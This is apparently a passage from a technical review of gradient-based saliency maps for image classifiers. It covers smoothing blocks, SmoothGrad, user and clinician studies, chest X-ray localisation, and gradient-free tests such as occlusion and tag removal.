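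The smoothing block blurs each feature map with a 3-by-3 filter, combines the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps. Because it keeps the originals, the block strengthens broad patterns without removing fine detail.

Bhusal and colleagues motivate this design with a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth function and w contains the weights. The gradient is H′(w · x) multiplied by w, so limiting the curvature of H limits how much the gradient can change. However, the gradient is always a multiple of w, so the map can change in brightness or sign but not in pattern. The analysis therefore doesn't explain why the highlights move in a deep network.

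They evaluated the maps on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. The table shows their results for the plain gradient of the predicted class's logit.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Output-side instability (lower is better) | Faithfulness by ROAD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, standard | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
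| Clothing, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Clothing, adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, standard | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
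| ImageNette, adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Sparsity is the Gini index of the attributions, which is 0 if all pixels have equal values and close to 1 if a single pixel has nearly all the weight. Adversarial training made the maps sparser on every dataset, and the smoothing block kept most of this gain.

Output-side stability compares how much a map changes with how much the logits change. Among nearby images with the same predicted label, the measure takes the largest value of

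‖(A − A′) / A‖ / ‖z − z′‖

Here A and A′ are the two maps, z and z′ are the two sets of logits, and the division by A is pixel by pixel. By this measure, the standard networks were the most stable on all three datasets, for both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Adversarial training reduced stability in every case. Smoothing restored some of it, but almost none for the plain gradient on CIFAR-10.

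The measure penalizes robust networks because it divides by the change in logits, which is smaller for them. If the numerator is 0.1 for two networks, but the logits of one change by 2 and those of the other by 0.5, the scores are 0.05 and 0.2, and the more robust network looks four times as unstable. The measure also penalizes sparse maps because they contain many values near zero, where an attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a change of 100%. The trade-off between sparsity and stability that Bhusal and colleagues report may therefore come partly from the formula.

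They also measured stability more directly, by adding noise to the images and comparing the maps using SSIM. The standard networks' maps were the least stable and the smoothed networks' maps the most stable, especially on ImageNette. This result matters more to users who want similar maps for similar photographs.

### Could chance explain the effect of the smoothing block?

Bhusal and colleagues tried mean and median filters in place of the Gaussian one. They set the Gaussian's standard deviation with a formula based on image size, which gives about 34 pixels for ImageNette. Over a 3-by-3 patch, a Gaussian that wide weights all nine positions almost equally, so it is practically a mean filter. Comparing the scores for these two filters therefore gives a clue to how much the scores vary by chance.

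Yet the instability score on ImageNette was 2.77 with the Gaussian filter and 2.52 with the mean filter. This difference is most likely due to variation between training runs. The Gaussian block improved the score from 2.88 to 2.77, which is less than half that difference, so the improvement could also be chance. Training several copies of each network would show whether it is.

In the comparison of filters, some smoothed networks also beat the standard ones on output-side stability. On ImageNette, for example, the networks with mean and median filters did so for both explanation methods. The CIFAR-10 score for Integrated Gradients with the Gaussian filter is 4.36 in the main results but 4.16 in the filter comparison. The standard network scored 4.25, so the two figures lead to opposite conclusions about whether the filter helped.

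### Faithfulness and human ratings

The ROAD scores in the table rose only slightly for clothing and CIFAR-10, and somewhat more for ImageNette. The scores come from different networks, and some networks may lose accuracy faster when pixels are removed.

Changing the explanation method had a larger effect than retraining, so it could be more useful to someone who wants to know which pixels matter when they are removed. On the standard networks, Integrated Gradients scored 0.32 for clothing, 0.42 for CIFAR-10 and 0.33 for ImageNette, well above the plain gradient on any of the retrained networks. Adversarial training raised the Integrated Gradients scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette to 0.49 and 0.40. On clothing, the score fell to 0.31, and to 0.28 with smoothing.

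Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps for 20 images, ten from each of the two smaller datasets. Each student saw the maps of all three networks without knowing which was which, and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
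|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the students found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's, and 15% chose the standard network's. Some students said that the standard network's maps were too noisy and that the adversarially trained network's maps missed the structure around the object.

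The ratings were about a point higher for the smoothed networks than for the standard ones, while the ROAD scores on the same two datasets rose by 0.01 and 0.04. The students did not have to predict a network's behavior or notice a mistake, so their ratings show that the maps were more persuasive, not that they were more accurate. Adding the smoothing block to adversarial training raised trust by only 0.06 points, a small gain on a five-point scale even if it is statistically significant.

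### Smoothing the map or smoothing the model

SmoothGrad uses averaging to produce a cleaner map without retraining. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared the networks' maps of the same photograph. The SmoothGrad maps resembled each other more than the plain gradient maps did, but they also differed considerably from the plain gradients they were meant to clarify.

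Their theory covers both effects. For stability, they ask how much a map can change if one training image is replaced. Their upper limit on this change shrinks as the noise level σ grows, in proportion to

(1/σ)^(1/(βc + 1))

Here β bounds how quickly the slope of the training loss changes with the weights, and c bounds the learning rate. If βc = 1, quadrupling the noise halves the limit. They define fidelity as closeness to the original gradient and show that the fidelity error is at most a constant times σ√m, where m is the number of input values. More noise therefore allows the map to move further from the gradient.

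Part of the gain in stability may come from the maps becoming fainter. Averaging a network with bounded outputs over wider noise makes its gradients smaller, and Ye and Farnia measure the difference between maps without dividing by their magnitude. Two very faint maps differ little by this measure even if they highlight different pixels.

Ye and Farnia recommend prioritizing fidelity when debugging a misclassified image and stability when looking for patterns in the world. This is sensible, but the explanation closest to the plain gradient isn't always the most faithful to the network. For input changes about as large as the smoothing noise, the smoothed gradient can predict the network's response better than the plain one.

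In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) compared smoothing the map with smoothing the network. They replaced the ReLUs in a convolutional network with softplus (β = 0.9) and trained it on ImageNette. Their measure of fine detail was a map's average spatial frequency, which is high for speckled maps and low for smooth ones. They defined the explanation gap as the difference between a map's average frequency and that of the plain gradient.

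| Network and map | Fine detail | Explanation gap |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| ReLU network, SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Softplus network, plain gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Softplus network, SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

Constraining the network to be smooth removed more speckle than SmoothGrad did, and the map was still the network's exact gradient. Applying SmoothGrad to the constrained network removed little more. SmoothGrad also made little difference on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, where the gap was 0.001, compared with 0.017 for a ResNet-50.

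The gap is zero for the plain gradient by definition, and it is a poor measure of faithfulness for other maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it an advantage that the gap doesn't change when a map is shifted or rotated. But if every highlight moved to the opposite side of the photograph, the gap would still be zero even though the explanation would be wrong. They also stopped training at preset accuracy levels to make the networks comparable, so their main comparison doesn't show how much smooth activations reduce accuracy.

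The two approaches are the same if the developer deploys the averaged classifier. Averaging the earlier ripple, 0.001 sin(10,000x₂), over noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 practically removes it, so SmoothGrad gives x₂ an attribution of almost zero. This attribution is exactly right for a classifier that averages its outputs over the same noise. For the original classifier, it is right about noticeable changes to x₂ but wrong about infinitesimal ones.

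### Explaining one network with another

If a developer keeps a standard network in use and trains a smoother copy only to explain it, the copy's map explains the copy's predictions, which can differ from the standard network's. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10.4 points, so the standard network must have been right and the adversarially trained one wrong on at least 10.4% of the test images. On ImageNette, the figure is at least 25.5%. Their evaluation left out all these images. It also left out every image that the standard network got wrong, and those mistakes are often what a developer most wants to explain.

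A smoother copy of a network can have similar accuracy but classify images differently. The standard and low-curvature networks scored 77.42% and 77.30% on CIFAR-100, but they could disagree on up to 45% of the images if they made their mistakes on different ones. Even when two networks agree on a label, they may have used different evidence. Adversarial training made networks ignore BlockMNIST's null block, so a map from such a copy wouldn't show that the standard network responds to it. Similarly, a smoother copy might ignore a hospital's tag that the deployed network relies on.

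The CelebA results of Serrurier and colleagues show how different two supposedly comparable classifiers can be. They reported explanation scores for the label "moustache", which applies to about 4% of the faces. The standard network found 47% of the moustaches and wrongly reported one on 1% of the other faces, which works out to an overall accuracy of about 97%. The 1-Lipschitz network found 86% but wrongly reported one on 24% of the other faces, which works out to about 76%. Because the two networks behave so differently, a better map from the 1-Lipschitz network does little to explain why the standard network made a decision.

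This objection no longer applies if the developer deploys the smoother network, because the map then describes the network that makes the decisions. The other concern remains, because a map may still look better without being more faithful. Training can also target a map's appearance. One ResNet-50 in the ClickMe comparison was trained both to classify images and to match human maps, and its score rose from 0.33 to 0.44. To check faithfulness, a user still has to change the input and see whether the deployed network responds as expected from the map.

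### The accuracy cost on ImageNet

The low-curvature results on CIFAR-100 suggest that networks can be made smoother with almost no loss of accuracy, but those networks handled small images and had no attention layers, which transformers depend on. On ImageNet, the 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50 of Serrurier and colleagues was 67% accurate, and a version with twice as many weights reached 70%. They report both 75% and 76% for a standard ResNet-50, so the constraint lowered accuracy by five to nine percentage points.

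However, a standard ResNet-50 is only one alternative to a smooth network. The most accurate network in the ClickMe comparison reached 85.8% accuracy, almost 16 points above the larger 1-Lipschitz network, although its maps agreed much less with people's, at 0.15.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same comparison lost only 1.2 points, with an accuracy of 74.8%. The 25.5-point drop on ImageNette therefore looks unusual, especially because Bhusal and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by only one brightness level out of 256 during training. Their network also gained little robustness, with 12.2% accuracy under attack compared with 1.6% for the standard network. A possible cause is that each step of the training attack was twice as large as the total change allowed. The ImageNette result is therefore better evidence about that training setup than about how much accuracy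 models generally lose when trained for robustness.

The ImageNet figures all predate 2025, so they don't establish what a smooth classifier would cost today.

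## Studies with users and medical images

Students who rated maps for Bhusal and colleagues found the maps of smoother networks more convincing. In *AIM* (2025), users preferred the Grad-CAM maps of a modified network to those of an ordinary one in 70.7% of comparisons. Participants in both studies only judged the maps and didn't use them for a task, so neither study shows whether the maps would help anyone use or repair a network.

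*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used a more realistic task, in which 200 participants looked at heatmaps and named the class that the model was focusing on. A correction that removes highlights for absent classes, such as "sheep" in a photograph of a horse and a dog, made their answers more accurate and raised their confidence and trust. But a map can do well on this test by highlighting a recognisable object, even if the model didn't rely on it. It is easier to judge whether maps are useful when people have to make a decision about the model or the image.

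### Spotting a faulty model

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted label and a map, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One model was sound. The others relied on the background, had learned from wrong labels, had random weights in the top layer, or had to classify breeds that were not in their training data.

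| Model (median rating) | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers also rejected the model with random weights and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. Their reasons were mostly wrong predictions and rarely the maps. For the model that relied on the background, most testers noticed that the map didn't highlight what they expected, yet their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. All the testers saw maps, so the study can't show how they would have rated the models without them. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people may depend less on labels in a field they know less well than dogs.

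The maps did contain evidence of the background problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The maps put a lot of weight on the background. A test that didn't depend on any map gave convincing evidence that the network had learned this shortcut. When the researchers gave the network skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, it told the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy.

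The similarity scores for the maps are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues emphasise scores of 0.78 to 0.98, but they computed these against a reference weighted with each method's own map of the empty background, so they partly compared each method with itself. Against a simple mask of the background, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08.

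The maps were little help in finding labelling errors. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps of mislabelled images with those from a network that had learned the correct labels. The average SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer looking through the maps would probably see nothing unusual.

### Cues that nobody mentioned

Developers often don't know which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, gave 200 people a similar rating task but warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only the predictions. The study also tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with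 example images, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

| Explanation (median rating) | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so the maps gave some information, but an undecided tester is unlikely to keep a model out of use. The warning did not change the SmoothGrad ratings. Only people who used TCAV and knew about the possible cue rejected the model. These medians are coarse, though, since people who had a warning and saw only the predictions rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

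One reason people struggled may be that maps can highlight a cue even when the network does not rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether each network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if the cue switched more than 85% of these images to its class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

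The next table gives the SSIM between the maps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network used the tag | Hand X-rays, network ignored it | Dogs, network used the tag | Dogs, network ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
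| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better when the network ignored the tag than when it used the tag. When a map highlights the tag, it is therefore worth testing whether the network relies on it, for example by adding the tag to other images, as the researchers did.

Maps also missed the blurred background on hand X-rays, with scores of only 0.13 to 0.21, although another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. Invisible cues are a practical concern. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner, which may leave traces all over an image.

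A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. On images without the tag, the maps of faulty and sound networks still differed, with an SSIM of only 0.32 to 0.42 for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. But the maps of two sound networks from different training runs can also look very different, so the difference wouldn't point a user to the tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise developers who suspect a visible cue to choose images that contain it and to explain the class that the cue predicts.

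*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. Such a score can show that explanations contain the information, but a person might still miss it.

### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, with or without maps, and then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. Each person saw only one kind of map, and one group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the model.

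In the first of three tasks, the model had learned to use the background to tell huskies from wolves. The model misclassified half of the images that participants saw, so knowing the animals didn't help. In the second, the model distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart. In the third, an ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often participants predicted the model's output correctly, averaged over the three tests.

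| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map that ignores the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |

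For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. For leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map. No method helped with the foxes.

The husky and wolf result is good evidence that maps can help people understand a biased model, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new images. It probably helped that snow and grass are easy to recognise once a map highlights them. The researchers had planted the cue, as with the bamboo forests and hospital tags. Integrated Gradients picked out a cue that nobody had planted, the word "charles" in the question classifier, but a developer would have to swap the name to confirm that finding.

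Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed with the foxes because they show which parts of an image the model relies on, but not which properties of those parts. A map may highlight the ears of both foxes without revealing whether their shape, size or colour matters. Maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. However, the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

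Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to participants, and perhaps slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness, as researchers currently measure it, is a poor guide to usefulness. But deletion scores are unreliable, so the result doesn't show that a more faithful map would be less useful. It does mean developers shouldn't choose a method for users by its deletion score alone.

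### Helping people judge a prediction

Users of a deployed classifier often just want to know whether to accept its answer. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, which found that attribution maps helped people no more than similar training images did.

The evidence from doctors is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. A study with so few scans could miss a small benefit, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

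Across the 51 studies, attribution maps tended to improve clinicians' opinions of a system but had less clear effects on decisions and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Explanations based on similar cases or on medical concepts improved decisions in several studies. Ud Din and colleagues describe the evidence as methodologically fragile and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

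A map could do harm if it makes doctors trust a system more without helping them recognise its mistakes. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, mention a survey in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, although its maps can stay the same when a network's weights are randomised.

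### Locating disease on chest X-rays

Medical researchers also use maps to locate disease, even though the classifier has learned only whether the disease is present. Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One has outlines around areas of pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung, and the other has boxes around areas of pneumonia.

They treated each pixel's attribution as a prediction of whether the pixel lies inside the marked area. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked area, and recall is the share of that area that the map highlights. Lowering the cut-off for highlighting a pixel increases recall but usually reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off, and a perfect map would score 1.

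For comparison, they trained dedicated networks on the outlines and boxes. They also averaged all the marked areas in the training and validation images into a single mask and used it for every patient.

| Source of the location | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest saliency method (Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Strongest saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
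| Same average mask for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Dedicated network | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which combines Integrated Gradients over whole regions of an image, was the only saliency method that beat the average mask on both collections. The dedicated networks, which had the advantage of learning from marked areas, beat every saliency method. This is a good reason to use such a network to locate disease, but it doesn't show that the saliency maps misdescribe the classifiers.

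The other tests had mixed results. When Arun and colleagues randomised the weights, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both collections, and the other five methods, including the plain gradient, failed on pneumothorax. This is almost the reverse of earlier results on ordinary photographs, possibly because of the pass mark. A method passed if randomisation changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray did. Chest X-rays show similar ribs and lungs, so a method that mostly traces edges may produce similar maps for different patients, which makes the test easier to pass. The plain gradient's speckled maps can differ so much between patients that the test is very hard to pass.

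To test repeatability, they trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps using SSIM. The scores ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI on pneumothorax, and from 0.270 to 0.836 for the same two methods on pneumonia. The dedicated networks scored 0.976 on pneumothorax and 0.802 on pneumonia. XRAI was the most repeatable saliency method and the best at locating disease, but it failed the randomisation test on both collections. Its maps may be repeatable partly because it takes its regions from the image rather than from the network.

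### Comparison with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined each condition as the reference, and a separate group outlined it again to show how well experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, so the main comparison used its maps from a combination of 30 networks.

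They measured overlap as the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. They also calculated a hit rate, the share of X-rays in which the most strongly highlighted point fell inside the reference outline. The two measures can disagree. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the overlap was only 0.078, but the strongest point was a hit.

On average, Grad-CAM's overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The results varied greatly by condition:

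- For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2% lower and the hit rate 65.9% lower, the largest gaps for both measures.
- For support devices, a category that covers equipment such as tubes and pacemakers, the overlap was 0.163 and the hit rate 0.357.
- For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'.
- For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the overlap was also significantly higher.

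Grad-CAM's hit rate wasn't significantly higher than the radiologists' for any condition. Its better overlap for consolidation and atelectasis may therefore mean only that these conditions have vague borders, which radiologists drew differently from one another. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on small or complicated shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. It located conditions better when the network was more confident. But the main comparison included only conditions that the network had correctly detected, so it doesn't show what a doctor would see when the network is wrong.

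### What overlap with a lesion can show

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the network or the map may cause poor overlap. For example, if a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's tag, a faithful map has no overlap with the radiologist's outline, but it exposes a fault in the network.

A network can also classify an X-ray correctly without using everything a radiologist outlines. Support devices had one of the highest classification scores in the study. Given a random X-ray with a device and a random one without, the network would rank them correctly 96.9% of the time. It might recognise a pacemaker from its metal case and ignore the wires, in which case a faithful map would cover only part of the outline. Blanking the outlined area and running the network again would help to distinguish these explanations. If the output hardly changes, the network probably didn't need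 that area, although it may have found the same evidence elsewhere.

Good overlap doesn't prove that a map is faithful either. In the study by Arun and colleagues, the average mask overlapped with pneumonia better than seven of the eight saliency methods, although it used neither the network nor the patient's X-ray. On the same pneumonia images, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation located the disease about as well when the network had random weights as when it was trained, and SmoothGrad did better with random weights. Much of the overlap must therefore come from the appearance of the X-rays and the usual position of the lungs.

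*Feature salience* (2026) finds that attributions tend to follow parts of an image that stand out visually, whether or not they are informative. Brain lesions often stand out on MRI scans, so a map can highlight a lesion even if the network's decision doesn't depend on it. Artificial lesions that researchers insert into scans to test explanation methods may be highlighted for the same reason, which could make the methods look better than they are.

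## Ways to explain a classifier without gradients

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether networks relied on a hospital's tag by adding the tag to other images and counting how many labels changed. A test like this doesn't need gradients or access to the weights, but the user has to know which change to try. A user who doesn't know needs a method that searches the image or a network designed to show how its score was computed. Someone who only wants to locate an object may not need to explain the classifier at all.

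### The effect of a chosen change

Bilodeau and colleagues propose repeated queries as a reliable way to learn how a model behaves near an input. To check whether the output can rise when p features change, the user draws n random settings of those features within a distance δ of their current values and runs the model on each. If any setting raises the output, the model responds to the features. The test gives no false alarms. If the output rises by at least ε somewhere in the range, the probability of detecting this is, according to their theorem,

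1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ

Here L is the model's Lipschitz constant, with distance measured as the largest change in any single feature. With a rise of 0.01, a range of 0.05 and L = 1, 5 queries give a 90% chance of detection for one feature. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the formula gives about 22,000 queries, slightly more than the paper's "roughly 20,000".

The formula underestimates the number of queries needed when the effect is largest at the edge of the range. Suppose the output stays level until a feature has risen by 0.04 and then climbs with a slope of 1. The output has risen by 0.01 at the edge, but only a fifth of the random settings raise it at all, compared with the two-fifths used in the formula. One feature then takes 11 queries, and ten features can take about 22 million.

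Evenly spaced queries do better. With three values per feature, each in the middle of a third of the range, every possible peak is close enough to a query to be detected. Certain detection therefore takes 3 queries for one feature and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten. But the user has to know L. If L is 10, each feature needs 26 values, which is impractical for ten features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of choosing the queries avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

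These numbers are so large because the user is asking whether any combination of small changes matters. An auditor who wants to know what happens when a hospital's tag is removed needs to test only that change. One extra run per image shows its effect on that image's classification, whatever the model's Lipschitz constant.

### Testing an X-ray tag in 200 images

Suppose an auditor suspects that a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's tag. A controlled test could go as follows:

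1. Draw 200 X-rays at random from those that have the tag, with no more than one per patient.
2. Make a copy of each without the tag, filling the gap so that it looks like an X-ray that never had one.
3. Make another copy with a control edit elsewhere. If all the X-rays carry a letter marking the patient's left or right side, erasing that letter is a good control because it also removes bright text. Filling in a patch of plain background would hardly change any pixels.
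4. Run the classifier on all three versions and record the probability of pneumonia.
5. For each patient, subtract the probability without the tag from the probability with the control edit.

The last step gives the effect of removing the tag beyond the effect of editing the image. Imagine that removing the tag lowers the probability by 0.12 on average and removing the letter lowers it by 0.02. The average difference is 0.10. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% interval is

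0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.20/√200 = 0.10 ± 0.028

The average effect is therefore probably between 0.07 and 0.13, which is strong evidence that the classifier uses the tag. With 50 images, the margin would be 0.055.

The auditor should also look at the individual differences, because an average of 0.10 with this standard deviation could come from a drop of 0.5 in a fifth of the images and no change in the rest. If the classifier is often almost certain, probabilities can hide an effect, so recording the logit difference between "pneumonia" and "normal" also helps. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the tag is harmless. An interval from −0.01 to 0.01 makes an average effect larger than 0.01 unlikely, but the auditor can conclude very little from one that runs from −0.10 to 0.10.

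This test fails mainly when something else in the image also identifies the hospital. If the scanner leaves its own traces, for example, the classifier may still recognise the hospital without the tag. Adding the tag to X-rays from other hospitals helps, because it shows whether the tag alone can change the prediction. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) ran a clear test of this kind. They placed a barely visible patch of noise on every "normal" chest X-ray and trained a network to recognise pneumonia. When they put the patch on the pneumonia X-rays instead, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

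### Finding the regions that matter

A user who has no particular cue in mind can use occlusion to test many parts of the image. Covering each square of an 8-by-8 grid in turn takes 65 runs of the classifier, including one on the original image. But covering one square at a time can miss redundant evidence. If the beak and the feathers are each enough to identify a bird, the classifier's score may barely change when only one of them is covered.

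Search methods look for sets of regions instead. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide a photograph into 64 regions of similar neighbouring pixels. A greedy search starts with a blank image and repeatedly restores the region that raises the class probability the most, until the image is complete. This search can miss two regions that are useful only together. Their method, TRACE, therefore samples whole sets of a fixed size, keeps the highest-scoring sets, and then samples the regions in them more often. The user can take the best set as the explanation or continue from it with a greedy search.

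One test used photographs that a ResNet-101 had classified correctly and measured the average class probability as image regions were restored in ranked order. Greedy search scored 0.841 and took about 4,080 runs per image. Starting the search from a TRACE set raised the score to 0.848 and reduced the runs to about 3,730. PhaseWin, a faster search, scored 0.804 with about 1,750 runs. Starting from TRACE made the deletion score slightly worse (0.142 instead of 0.130), so the set that best restores a prediction isn't necessarily the one whose removal weakens it most.

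Gu and colleagues report that search methods score far better than gradient methods. This is partly because the search maximises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The result shows that the selected regions can produce the prediction when the rest of the image is blank, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier relied on those regions in the intact photograph.

SHAP doesn't need gradients either, but the impossibility theorem still applies to it. It also takes a lot of computation. For their tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 subsets of features and 100 background examples, or up to 50,000 evaluations for one explanation. A user who wants to know what happens when a feature changes could test that directly by changing it, with far fewer evaluations.

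### Training a network to draw the mask

Searching for a new mask for every image is slow, so some researchers train a second network to produce one in a single pass. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) gave this network the classifier's internal activations. They trained it to produce masks that kept enough of the image for the classifier to recognise, while leaving the classifier as uncertain as possible about the rest. Penalties kept the masks small and smooth. Training uses gradients, but the explanation is a region that anyone can test by masking the image. With ten training examples per class, the network's error in locating objects was within 0.7 percentage points of its error with the full training set.

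A mask can also exploit a weakness of the classifier, as an adversarial change to the image does. To prevent this, Phang and colleagues kept training the classifier on masked images and used many saved versions of it to train the masks. This reduced the error in locating objects from 35.7% to 33.4% on held-out ImageNet photographs. But these masks mark what any of the versions could use, and Phang and colleagues warn that they may not explain a specific one. For an audit, masks trained with the deployed classifier alone are therefore a better choice, even though they locate objects less well.

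Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, leave the classifier's weights unchanged and train a small added module. The module turns the classifier's features into a heatmap, which is multiplied with the image as a mask, and the classifier tries to label the result. They also show a case in which a mask and its complement both lead to the correct label. No single region is the important one in such a case, so a user given one mask should also run the classifier on the rest of the image.

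### When masking creates unnatural images

All of these methods can mislead if the fill is unlike anything in the training data. Removing a small tag from an X-ray is usually safe because many X-rays have no tag, but Hooker and colleagues found that covering most of a photograph in grey is not.

Users can check whether the fill used to cover part of an image affects the classifier's output by covering regions that should be irrelevant and by repeating the test with another fill. If the results depend heavily on the fill, the test is measuring the classifier's reaction to the fill as well as the loss of evidence. An image generator can fill the gap more naturally, but it has its own biases and might restore the evidence that the user removed.

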